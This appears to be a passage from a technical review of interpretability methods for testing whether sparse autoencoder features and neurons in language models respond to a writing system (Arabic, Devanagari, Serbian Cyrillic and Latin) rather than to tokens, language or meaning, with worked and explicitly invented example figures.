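The language model in that study had only one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP. The researchers trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the activations of those neurons, and feature 3450 seemed to respond to Arabic script. To check this on millions of tokens, they needed a rule that a computer could apply. They scored how strongly a piece of text $s$ points to Arabic script:

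$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule, and the second is easy to compute because Arabic letters occupy known Unicode blocks. $P(\text{Arabic})$ is the share of Arabic script in the training text, about 0.0013. $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character in $s$ is Arabic and $10^{-10}$ if any character is not. For a single token that holds only part of a character, the researchers sampled places where the token occurs and counted how often it belonged to Arabic text.

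Fragments need one more step. The model reads the letter ث as two tokens, D8 and AB, and AB alone is weak evidence of Arabic. The researchers therefore scored each token together with different amounts of the text leading up to it, and kept the highest score. With natural logarithms, the rule gives these values (the 1% is an invented figure):

| Token | $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
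| AB after D8, which completes ث | 1 | 6.6 |
| A lone fragment that belongs to Arabic text 1% of the time | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| A space after an Arabic word | $10^{-10}$ | −16.4 |

The rule is lenient with fragments. If everything that scores above zero counts as Arabic, a fragment counts when more than 0.13% of its occurrences are in Arabic text. The rule is strict with spaces and common punctuation, which never count as Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

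The shares of Arabic given earlier come from this rule. Arabic made up 81% of all the tokens on which the feature was active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share of Arabic in the training text. The weak activations also matter less because, in a one-layer model, a feature changes the output roughly in proportion to its activation. Most of this feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

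To measure false alarms and missed tokens together, the researchers correlated the feature's activation with whether the score was above zero. The correlation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. If the feature were only ever on or off, the square of the correlation would roughly equal precision (the share of the feature's firings that are on Arabic tokens) times recall (the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature fires). A precision of 81% would then imply a recall of about 68%. Activations vary in strength, so this recall figure is only a rough estimate.

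The missed tokens followed a pattern, since other features fired on the prefix "al-" and on the first fragments of split letters. Separate features for first and last fragments make sense for a model that predicts the next token, because a first fragment such as D8 must be followed by one that completes the letter, while a last fragment such as AB can be followed by a new letter, a space or a full stop. Bricken and colleagues found the same alternation between features in Tamil. In Chinese, one feature fired on both whole characters and final fragments, and another on first fragments. A single feature's recall can therefore be low even when several features together cover the script well.

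The researchers also checked whether the SAE had rediscovered a neuron that already responded to Arabic. They searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron and found Arabic script in only one neuron's list, which had one Arabic example, one Cyrillic and 18 English. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The same neuron was the best match for the model's Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1, so a search through neurons would have missed both features.

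### Sampling and sorting the tokens

Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things appear to respond to just one if a researcher reads only the examples that activate them most. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each for their manual ratings.

Results from such a sample need to be weighted by how often each activation strength occurs, because weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. Suppose 80% of a feature's activations are weak, with a precision of 25%, and 20% are strong, with a precision of 98%. The true precision is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 98%, or about 40%. Equal numbers of weak and strong examples would give about 62%, and the strongest examples alone would give 98%.

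The next step is to sort the tokens by type, since a script claim makes a different prediction for each.

| Type | Examples in Hindi text | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead bytes | E0; E0 A4; a space merged with E0 A4 | The merged token may look like a plain space |
| Other byte tokens | B9 | Every script uses them |
| Whole characters | ह, ी | A vowel sign counts as a character |
| Words and parts of words | हिन्दी | Some may be common to Hindi and Marathi |
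| Spaces | space, line break | They belong to no script |
| Punctuation | comma, danda | The danda also ends Bengali sentences |
| Digits | 7, ७ | Only ७ is a Devanagari digit |

*A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers* (2026) uses a similar division for a method that leaves out bytes that are easy to predict from context. In Russian text, the method dropped 54% of lead bytes and 42% of continuation bytes, but only 12% of basic Latin letters. A lead byte in running Russian text thus adds little information beyond its context, and there is no reason to expect one feature to respond to all these types in the same way.

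We can then compute precision and recall for each type. The following invented figures are for a candidate Devanagari feature tested on a sample of Hindi, English and a little Thai. The model splits some letters into three single bytes.

| Type | Hindi tokens | Of these, firing | Other tokens | Of these, firing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead byte E0 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% |
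| Other byte tokens | 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 5 | 89% | 1% |
| Whole characters | 3,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| Words and parts of words | 2,000 | 40 | 60,000 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| Spaces, punctuation, digits | 2,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | – | 0% |
| **All** | 13,000 | 2,040 | 75,100 | 100 | 95% | 16% |

The feature's overall precision is 95% only because the sample has so little Thai. 93% of the firing is on one byte, E0, and the feature fires on 95% of the E0 bytes in Thai, the same rate as in Hindi. If the sample had as many E0 bytes from Thai as from Hindi, precision would fall to about 52%. Looking at examples would probably not reveal the problem, because almost all of them would be in Hindi. The firing rate on the same token in another script doesn't depend on the mix of the sample, so researchers should always report it alongside precision.

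Spaces can also make a feature look specific to Hindi script if the researcher counts every token in a Hindi passage as Hindi. A feature that fires only on the spaces in Hindi text would then have perfect precision without firing on a single letter. It's safer to compute precision twice, once counting these spaces as Hindi and once not, and to report what share of the feature's firing occurs on them.

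### Inputs that separate the explanations

Some explanations of a feature always coincide in ordinary text, so the audit also needs text made to separate them. One rival explanation to test in every case is that the feature responds to a particular token wherever it occurs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tried to predict which input tokens would activate each feature, and all but 24% of the features were activated by a single token. *SAGE* (2025), which has a language model propose and test hypotheses about features, describes one feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b as a strong detector of the two characters 的一, with a weak response to another character outside Chinese. Someone who had seen this feature fire only on Chinese text might have called it a Chinese feature.

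For a feature that fires on Hindi, these inputs test the main alternatives:

| Input | What firing would suggest |
|---|---|
| Thai or Tamil letters, which also begin with E0 | A response to the lead byte |
| The byte A4 alone between English words | A response to that byte |
| The bytes of ह in the wrong order (B9, A4, E0) | A response to bytes, whether or not they form a letter |
| The emoji 🤔, whose bytes are F0 9F A4 94 | A response to A4, or to any character split into bytes |
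| One Hindi word in an English sentence | A response to the word itself, not to a whole passage of Hindi |
| Hindi text with a corrupted encoding | A response to continuation bytes or to garbled text |
| The same space token between English words | A response to spaces in general |

The corrupted text is easy to make and common enough on the web that a model has probably seen it in training. If a program reads the UTF-8 bytes of ह as Latin-1, an older encoding, it displays à¤¹. Saving those three characters as UTF-8 gives C3 A0 C2 A4 C2 B9. The continuation bytes A4 and B9 remain, but the lead byte E0 and the Devanagari letter are gone. A feature that fires on this text isn't simply detecting Devanagari letters, but it could still be tracking Hindi more broadly, because a large model may recognise garbled Hindi as Hindi.

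If a feature fires on हिन्दी in an English sentence, it may be reacting to anything out of place, so the test should also include versions of the sentence with a Thai word and a Russian word in that position.

Isolated and reordered bytes are not valid text. Many programs replace them without warning with a placeholder character, which has its own bytes, so the researcher should pass token IDs to the model directly. The researcher should also check how the tokenizer splits the emoji, because it may have a single token for the whole emoji and never produce A4 as a separate token. Sequences like B9 A4 E0 will be rare in the training data of both the model and the SAE, so a feature's failure to fire on them is weaker evidence than its failure to fire on real Thai.

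### When a feature fires on spaces

A feature that fires on spaces may still be a script feature, because attention can bring information about the earlier text to a space.

Bricken and colleagues found a clear case of this outside natural language, in a feature that responded to DNA sequences. They identified DNA with a rule that accepted only the letters A, T, C and G. In the string 5'-TCT, the feature fired on the punctuation before the letters. DNA should follow this prefix, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that came next. The rule also excluded the space in TGG AGT, although both halves are DNA. In all but two of the displayed cases where the feature and the rule disagreed, the feature was right. The Hebrew feature's correlation with its script rule was only 0.55. Part of the gap probably comes from the feature firing on spaces and punctuation,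 and the researchers attribute another part to a separate feature that handled the lead byte D7.

What decides the matter is whether the same space token gets a different activation after different text. To make sure the token is the same, the prompt can simply end with the space, so that there is no following word for it to merge with. Four kinds of prompt are enough to separate three explanations:

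| Text before the space | Feature for spaces | Feature for the last word's script | Feature for the passage's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English passage ending in an English word | fires | silent | silent |
| English passage ending in a Hindi word | fires | fires | silent |
| Hindi passage ending in an English word | fires | silent | fires |
| Hindi passage ending in a Hindi word | fires | fires | fires |

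If the feature fires on spaces after English text as often as after Hindi text, the claim that it is script-specific fails, at least for spaces. If it fires only after Hindi, its firing depends on the preceding text, and testing it on Russian and Thai passages can show whether any non-English text has the same effect. Even a feature that passes this test may respond to the Hindi language rather than to Devanagari, and telling these apart requires a different experiment.

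### Feature absorption

A script feature can also fail to fire on tokens that plainly belong to the script. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the typical case, in which a feature for tokens that begin with S fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced such gaps to the way SAEs are trained. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired there instead and had taken over part of the broader feature's role. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the broader feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's vector. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short"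 far more than setting any other feature to zero. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from it, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why. In a simple example, the first number in a vector stands for Devanagari and the second for था, the Hindi word for "was". Other Hindi words have the vector (1, 0), and था has (1, 1). If an SAE has one feature for each number, both must fire on था, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the था feature instead has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct था perfectly by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The Devanagari feature can then have encoder weights of (1, −1), which make it fire on every Hindi word except था.

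Absorption arises when one property always implies another, as था always implies Devanagari. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Every word and letter implies its script, so a script feature with perfect recall would be surprising.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. SAEs with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall for first letters, and those with many had the reverse. To measure absorption, they train a linear probe to recognise the property, then find tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the main features miss. On those tokens, they test whether a single other feature has a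 dominant effect on the output and points partly in the probe's direction. They think this method underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed part or where the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information to another token.

Most of this work concerns first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test to families of related concepts. Applying it to a script would be straightforward, since Unicode supplies the labels for training the probe. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" fits absorption, but it would also fit if the other feature fires on "al-" without containing a general Arabic component. Either way, a researcher with a low-recall candidate should list the tokens it misses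 and check which other features fire on them. If one other feature fires on the missed tokens, the combined recall of the pair is more informative than the recall of either.

### When the strongest examples mislead

People usually form a first guess about a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly, but that guess depends heavily on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something.

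The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the neuron's top ten or random ones. For 25 neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But a neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that we have no particular reason to expect the model to use. A convincing pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit means anything.

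Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changes from one dataset to the next. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it has a top ten in every dataset. SAE features may be somewhat less vulnerable to misinterpretation because they are zero on most text, so a researcher can see when a dataset doesn't activate them at all.

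A feature for any non-Latin text can look like an Arabic feature if the dataset contains little text in other non-Latin scripts. In a collection of English web pages with a little Arabic and almost no Hebrew or Thai, for example, the feature's strongest examples will be mostly Arabic. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less exposed to the illusion, partly because the strongest examples for each came from at least two parts of a mixed dataset. Using varied sources doesn't help much here if they are all in English. Researchers should list the strongest examples separately for each script, using samples of similar size.

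### How automatic labels arise and disagree

*DECODE* (2026) reports that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so checking every automatic label by hand is impractical. Bricken and colleagues generated their labels by giving Anthropic's Claude 2 49 examples per feature: ten of the strongest activations, two from each of 12 intervals of weaker activation, five chosen at random, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appeared in other contexts. Claude wrote a description of the feature and then, in a fresh conversation, used it to predict the feature's activations on 60 new examples.

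More recent practice is similar but stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range. A different model then tests the description on separate articles. Some test examples are deliberately difficult because the feature does not fire on them but another feature with a similar direction does. For a script feature, passages that contain the same bytes in another script would serve the same purpose.

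A label can pass such tests and still mislead. Bricken and colleagues repeated their procedure on a model with randomly shuffled weights, and its features had a higher median score than the original model's. Many of the random model's features fired on a single token, which is easy to describe. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on new text resembling the text that activates them. Eight features whose labels had scored above 0.9 never fired on the new text, although in three cases the cause may be how the passages began. Karne's results for Serbian show that labels can fail when only the script changes.

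Labels are harder to judge when a feature fires on spaces. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model judge labels from examples in which the most active words are marked. Its instructions tell the judge to treat the marked words as the main evidence and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. This is sensible for most features, but if the marked token is a space in a Hebrew sentence, the label "Hebrew text" describes only the surrounding words, so the judge might reject it even if it is correct.

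Labels may also omit the property that a feature was selected for. Andrylie and colleagues classed feature 5889 in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-1B as specific to English, but its automatic label mentions numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation, not English. The label predicted where the feature fires with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.64. The selection may be as questionable as the label, because the feature's entropy of 1.90 corresponds to firing spread over nearly seven languages, although no other language reached half the English rate.

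Neuronpedia shows what happens when two models label the same feature. The following features come from SAEs for the smallest version of GPT-2:

| Layer and feature | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini | Tokens the feature promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, no. 7800 | "Hebrew text" | non-Latin scripts, "particularly Arabic letters" | Arabic letters and fragments |
| 5, no. 2866 | Hebrew characters and words | non-English characters or scripts | Arabic letters and fragments |
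| 4, no. 9528 | mixed characters, possibly an encoding problem | "Arabic characters" | Arabic letters and fragments |
| 0, no. 1504 | words related to the Arabic language | references to the Arabic language | "Arabic", "Arab", "Hebrew", "Persian" |

The last column lists the tokens that become more likely when the feature's direction is added to the output. For feature 7800, the top token is "Ù", which is how GPT-2's vocabulary writes the byte D9, and the list also includes "Ø", the byte D8. Both bytes begin Arabic letters. The Hebrew lead byte D7 ("×") is not in the top ten. Feature 2866 in layer 5 promotes nearly the same tokens. If the labelling model received tokens in this notation, that could explain why it suggested an encoding problem for feature 9528, because Arabic text also shows up as "Ù" and "Ø" when a program decodes it wrongly.

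On this evidence, "Arabic" is a better label than "Hebrew" for feature 7800. However, promoted tokens indicate how a feature might affect the output, not what makes it fire, and Neuronpedia's pages for these features list no activating text that could settle the question. The pages give the share of tokens on which each feature fires, which is 0.005% for feature 7800. The dashboard is based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so if the share was measured on those prompts, the feature fired on only about 160 tokens. The prompts came from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages.

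Even when two labels agree, the feature may not respond to the script. Both models connect feature 1504 with the Arabic language, probably correctly, but the feature promotes English words for languages and peoples, so it seems to concern Arabic as a topic. A researcher who searched Neuronpedia for "Arabic" would find it alongside features for the script. Running the English sentence "She speaks Arabic" and a sentence in Arabic script through GPT-2 would distinguish topic features from script features. To test feature 7800, a researcher can run Hebrew, Arabic and Persian passages through the model and record the feature's activation at every D7, D8 and D9 byte and at the bytes that follow them.

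## Separating script from language, wording and meaning

To find out whether a unit responds to a passage's script, language, wording or meaning, researchers make a second version of the passage that differs in one of these and check whether the unit stays active.

In practice, every such change alters something else. The Serbian examples in this table start from *Grad je miran* ("The city is calm").

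| Change | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between native scripts | Град је миран | Tokens; how common such text was in training |
| Romanisation | Hindi राम to *rāma* | Tokens; how natural the spelling is; sometimes the information in the text |
| Shuffling the words | *je miran Grad* | Meaning; fluency; often the last word |
| Paraphrase | *U gradu je tiho* ("It is quiet in the city") | Tokens; grammar; often the last word |
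| Translation | Russian Город спокоен | Wording; grammar; tokens; often script |

Romanisation has the most side effects. A standard letter-by-letter conversion turns the Hindi name राम into *rāma*, but Hindi speakers write it "Ram". Urdu spelling omits most short vowels, so converting کتاب ("book") letter by letter gives something like *ktab* instead of *kitab*. Romanising Chinese loses information. The words for "buy" and "sell" become *mǎi* and *mài*, or just *mai* for both if the tone marks are omitted.

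Serbian avoids these problems because it has two matching alphabets, but the two versions still differ in their tokens and in how much similar text the model has seen. For example, Serbian in Latin letters looks much like Croatian and Bosnian, while no other language written in Cyrillic resembles Serbian as closely.

### Native against romanised text

Verma and colleagues used romanisation to find out what language-associated units respond to. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with text from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. Their eleven languages were English, Spanish and nine that use non-Latin scripts: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

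The researchers used the ICU software library to romanise the text, once with diacritics and once without. They ran the LAPE selection separately on the native text and on each romanised version, then compared the selected units. The Jaccard similarity between the native and romanised sets was mostly below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. The units selected for romanised text also had almost nothing in common with those selected for English, so the models were not just treating romanised Hindi as English.

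The separation persisted beyond the early layers, where different tokens make it inevitable. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between neurons peaked at only about 0.3, around layer 9, and the overlap between SAE features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that language-associated units are tied to script.

Another possible explanation is that the models didn't understand the romanised text. To check this, the researchers had the models translate it into English and evaluated the results with BERTScore, which uses a language model to score how closely a translation matches a reference.

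| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The Russian result is good evidence against this alternative, because the models translated romanised Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic, yet the reported overlap was still low. Poor understanding remains a plausible explanation for the Urdu and Japanese results. For Japanese, the conversion may be at fault. ICU's general-purpose conversion gives Chinese characters their Mandarin pronunciation even in Japanese text, so 日本 ("Japan") becomes *rì běn* instead of *Nihon*. If the researchers used that conversion, the romanised Japanese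 was partly Chinese.

Another of their results suggests that "tied to script" is too narrow a description. The units selected for the two romanised versions overlapped only slightly more than those selected for native and romanised text. Script can't explain the differences between the two romanised sets, because both versions use Latin script and differ only in diacritics. The units may depend on particular letters and tokens, or the selection procedure may be unstable.

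### How rerunning LAPE changes the comparison

The way LAPE works gives a reason to suspect the selection procedure, though the study did not test this. A unit's score depends on the comparison set. When Verma and colleagues reran LAPE on romanised text, they changed both the Hindi text and the text they compared it with, so Russian, for example, was also in Latin letters. A unit can therefore lose its place in the Hindi set even if it responds to Hindi exactly as before.

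The next table gives two invented units. One responds to Latin letters. The other responds to Hindi in either script and also to romanised Russian, perhaps because romanised Hindi and romanised Russian are both unusual spellings.

| | Latin-letter unit | Hindi unit |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on native Hindi, Russian, English | 1%, 1%, 40% | 40%, 1%, 1% |
| **LAPE, native run** | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Firing on romanised Hindi, Russian, English | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40%, 40%, 1% |
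| **LAPE, romanised run** | 1.10 | 0.75 |

In the native run, both units have low scores, so LAPE could select one for English and the other for Hindi. In the romanised run, both scores are much higher, so LAPE would probably select neither. Yet the Latin-letter unit fires at the same rate on the same English text in both runs, and the Hindi unit fires on 40% of Hindi tokens in both scripts.

The study's own results contain a hint that this happened. A later experiment used a set of English neurons that LAPE had selected only in the native run. English is already in Latin letters and has few diacritics, so its text barely changed between runs. These neurons most likely dropped out of the selection because the text in the other languages changed.

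Two alternatives avoid the problem. A researcher can score every unit once on a pool of both native and romanised text, counting each version as a separate language. Or the researcher can select units on native Hindi, keep that list fixed, and measure how often each unit fires on romanised Hindi. The second approach is easier to interpret because it gives a result for each unit.

### Shuffled words and the structure of languages

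Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the word order. When they ran the selection again, the original and shuffled sets overlapped by about 0.60 on average, and often by more than 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. SAE features for several languages in Latin script overlapped less, while the neurons stayed stable in most languages.

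The Chinese, Japanese and Thai results need checking because the paper does not state how word boundaries were found in text without spaces. A program that splits text at spaces would treat most Chinese sentences as a single word and leave them unshuffled, which would automatically produce high overlap. Korean, Russian and Bulgarian are written with spaces, so their results don't have this problem.

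High overlap after shuffling shows that most selected units don't depend on normal word order, but it doesn't show that they detect script. A unit that fires on था ("was") would still be selected, since shuffling moves whole words. The requirement that SAE features fire in at least 98% of a language's examples also tends to exclude features that depend on a particular grammatical construction.

Verma and colleagues then asked whether the units carry information about linguistic structure. They used lang2vec, a database that describes each language's family, grammar and sounds. For each unit, they took its average activation in every language and fitted a simple linear model to predict a property in the database, such as membership of a language family. They tested each prediction on languages left out of the fit and scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation between languages that the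 prediction explains.

Units selected in both the native and romanised runs scored higher than those selected in only one. So the units least affected by a change of script tend to be the ones most closely related to linguistic structure. The same was not true of units that survived a shuffle. Surviving neurons scored about the same as other neurons, and surviving SAE features scored lower than other SAE features.

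This evidence is weaker than the overlap results. If the probes covered the same eleven languages as the romanisation test, each round of testing used only two or three of them. Script and language family are also correlated in this sample. Hindi and Marathi share both, as do Russian and Bulgarian, so a unit that responds to Cyrillic letters would predict fairly well which languages are Slavic.

### Serbian in two scripts

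Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters. The study used 30 sets of three short sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and recorded every SAE feature active at the last token, without selecting for language.

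Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. A sentence and its paraphrase in the other script had an overlap of 0.47. The paraphrase result matters because a model could have learned to link the two versions of a well-known sentence, but it is unlikely to have seen the original in one script alongside a paraphrase in the other.

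Karne also reports that changing the script affected the features less than paraphrasing did, but the results by model size show that this is true only of the larger models. The paraphrase column averages the figures for Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic.

| Model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
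| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script reduced overlap more than paraphrasing did. The overlap after a change of script was 0.50, not far above the 0.42 for unrelated text. In the largest model, the gap between these two kinds of overlap was more than five times as wide.

Karne's larger study, published in June, used 300 sentences from FLORES+ in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected about 4% of the English, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian ones. The study also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. The main results use SAEs with 16,384 features on all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

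| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The 0.39 is the study's measure of shared meaning, because the two texts have only meaning in common. This measure peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that many features respond to content regardless of how it is written.

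The middle rows are harder to compare. Translation also changes the wording, so the drop to 0.50 is not due to language alone. The wording figure comes from English, while the script figure comes from Serbian. The March study made a fairer comparison, between Serbian paraphrases and Serbian transliterations, and also found that changing the script affected the 27B model less than changing the wording.

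The results followed a similar order in smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B, but the values differed. In Llama, the overlap between scripts averaged 0.48. The SAEs for Llama also differed in type and size, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the language model.

### What the last token leaves out

Both Serbian studies recorded features only at the last token. Most written sentences end with a full stop, which is the same token after Latin and Cyrillic text. The March study's statement that the two scripts have no tokens in common can therefore be true only of the letters. Karne does not report what the last tokens were, so readers can only infer how much a shared last token affected the results.

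A shared full stop can't explain the high overlap by itself, because unrelated sentences also tend to end with one and their overlap was far lower. But features for Cyrillic or Latin letters would usually be inactive at a full stop, so this measure would miss nearly all of them even if the model had dozens for each script. The 0.73 therefore reflects what the model retains at the end of a sentence and is weak evidence about how it processes the letters.

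Karne compared the last token with two pooling methods, which combine all the tokens in a sentence. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, and max pooling takes the highest values. With mean pooling, the order of the results was the same (script, wording, language, meaning), but the overlaps varied erratically between layers. With max pooling, nearly every overlap was close to 1, even for unrelated sentences. Karne used the last token because only it separated related from unrelated text cleanly.

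Using only the last token's activation is reasonable for studying meaning, since that token can attend to the whole sentence, but it is a poor way to test a suspected letter or script feature. Mean pooling before the SAE gives the SAE a vector unlike those it was trained on.

Serbian allows a better comparison because every word in one script corresponds to a word in the other. A researcher can record the features at the last token of each word, compare *grad* with град, and average the overlaps, reporting full stops, commas and digits separately. If the overlap is much lower at words than at full stops, the result for the sentence's last token understates the effect of script.

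### Why equal token counts don't rule out tokenization

In the March study, Karne argues that tokenization does not explain the results. The two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average, and the size of this difference barely correlated with feature overlap (0.055).

However, two texts can have the same number of tokens and still be split differently. A tokenizer might split *grad* into "gr" and "ad" but град into "г" and "рад". The correlation also can't detect an effect that is the same size in every sentence. If the different tokens lowered the overlap by 0.2 in every sentence, the effect would be large but the correlation would be zero.

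Token counts differed more in the longer sentences of the June study, averaging 45.0 in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin letters. Karne found a correlation of −0.17 between the difference in token count and the overlap, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap. The number of extra tokens therefore seems to matter little, but it is still unknown whether the kind of token matters.

Tokenization is a threat only to claims about what differs between versions of a sentence. Different tokens should make two versions look less alike, so an overlap of 0.73 is impressive despite them. Tokenization could account for part of the remaining 0.27, and for much more of the gap between native and romanised text. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) found in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* that romanisation reduces the number of tokens needed for text in segmental scripts, whose letters stand for individual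 sounds.

Verma and colleagues reply that the separation persists in the middle layers, well after the model has read the tokens. That persistence doesn't show what caused the separation, because everything in the later layers is still computed from those tokens.

A direct test is to split both versions of a word the same way. By supplying token IDs instead of text, a researcher can pass *grad* to the model as g, r, a, d and *град* as г, р, а, д. This makes both versions less natural, to about the same degree. If the units that responded differently to the two scripts now respond alike, the splitting caused the difference. If they still respond differently, the cause must be the letters or the model's training on each script.

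### How "script-bound" and "script-invariant" can both be right

Verma and colleagues call language-associated units script-bound, and Karne calls the features in the Serbian studies script-invariant. The two lines of research differ in at least four ways.

| | Romanisation study | Serbian studies |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | Those selected for a language | Every active feature |
| Spelling | Mechanical romanisation | Two native alphabets |
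| Tokens | All | The last one |
| Models | Llama 3 and 3.2, Gemma 2 | Gemma 3, with Llama 3.1 as a check |

The choice of units could explain the whole disagreement. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, about 22 features were active on each text on average. If both versions of a sentence activate 22 features, an overlap of 0.73 means that they share 18 or 19 and that three or four are unique to each version. Those three or four could be the same in every sentence, with one group for Cyrillic and another for Latin letters. A search for language-associated units would then pick out exactly these two groups and find no overlap between them, even though most of the active features are the same.

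Results from Gurgurov and colleagues are consistent with this. They used naturally occurring romanised Hindi and Arabic, averaged the vectors over each sentence, and trained a linear probe to tell native from romanised text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones, while the vectors for the two versions of a sentence became less similar. A probe needs only one direction in which the scripts differ, so it can easily detect script even when the vectors share most of their content. When Saji and colleagues copied such vectors between prompts, a Hindi word's meaning transferred equally well from either script.

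The low accuracy in the early layers is puzzling, though, because native and romanised text consist of different tokens, which should make the scripts easy to tell apart from the start. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect how well the probe works at each depth.

The unnatural spelling probably also contributes. Karne criticises the romanisation study for this reason, arguing that romanising text changes both its script and its naturalness. The low overlap between text with and without diacritics supports this criticism. But the larger models understood romanised Russian well, which suggests that spelling isn't the full explanation.

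Differences between models matter less than they might seem to. Karne found an overlap of 0.48 between scripts in Llama-3.1-8B, still about twice what Verma and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Both found that overlap increases with model size, from 0.11 to 0.25 in the two Llama models and from 0.50 to 0.65 in Gemma 3.

The most likely reading is that most features active at the end of a sentence don't depend much on its script, while the few that distinguish one language from the rest often do. Two more experiments would test this. The first would select language-associated units on Serbian in each script, using a single pool of comparison texts. The second would count all the active features on Hindi in native and romanised script. If the selected Serbian units overlap little and the Hindi features overlap a lot, the choice of units explains the disagreement. If the Serbian units overlap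 a lot and the Hindi features overlap little, the spelling explains it.

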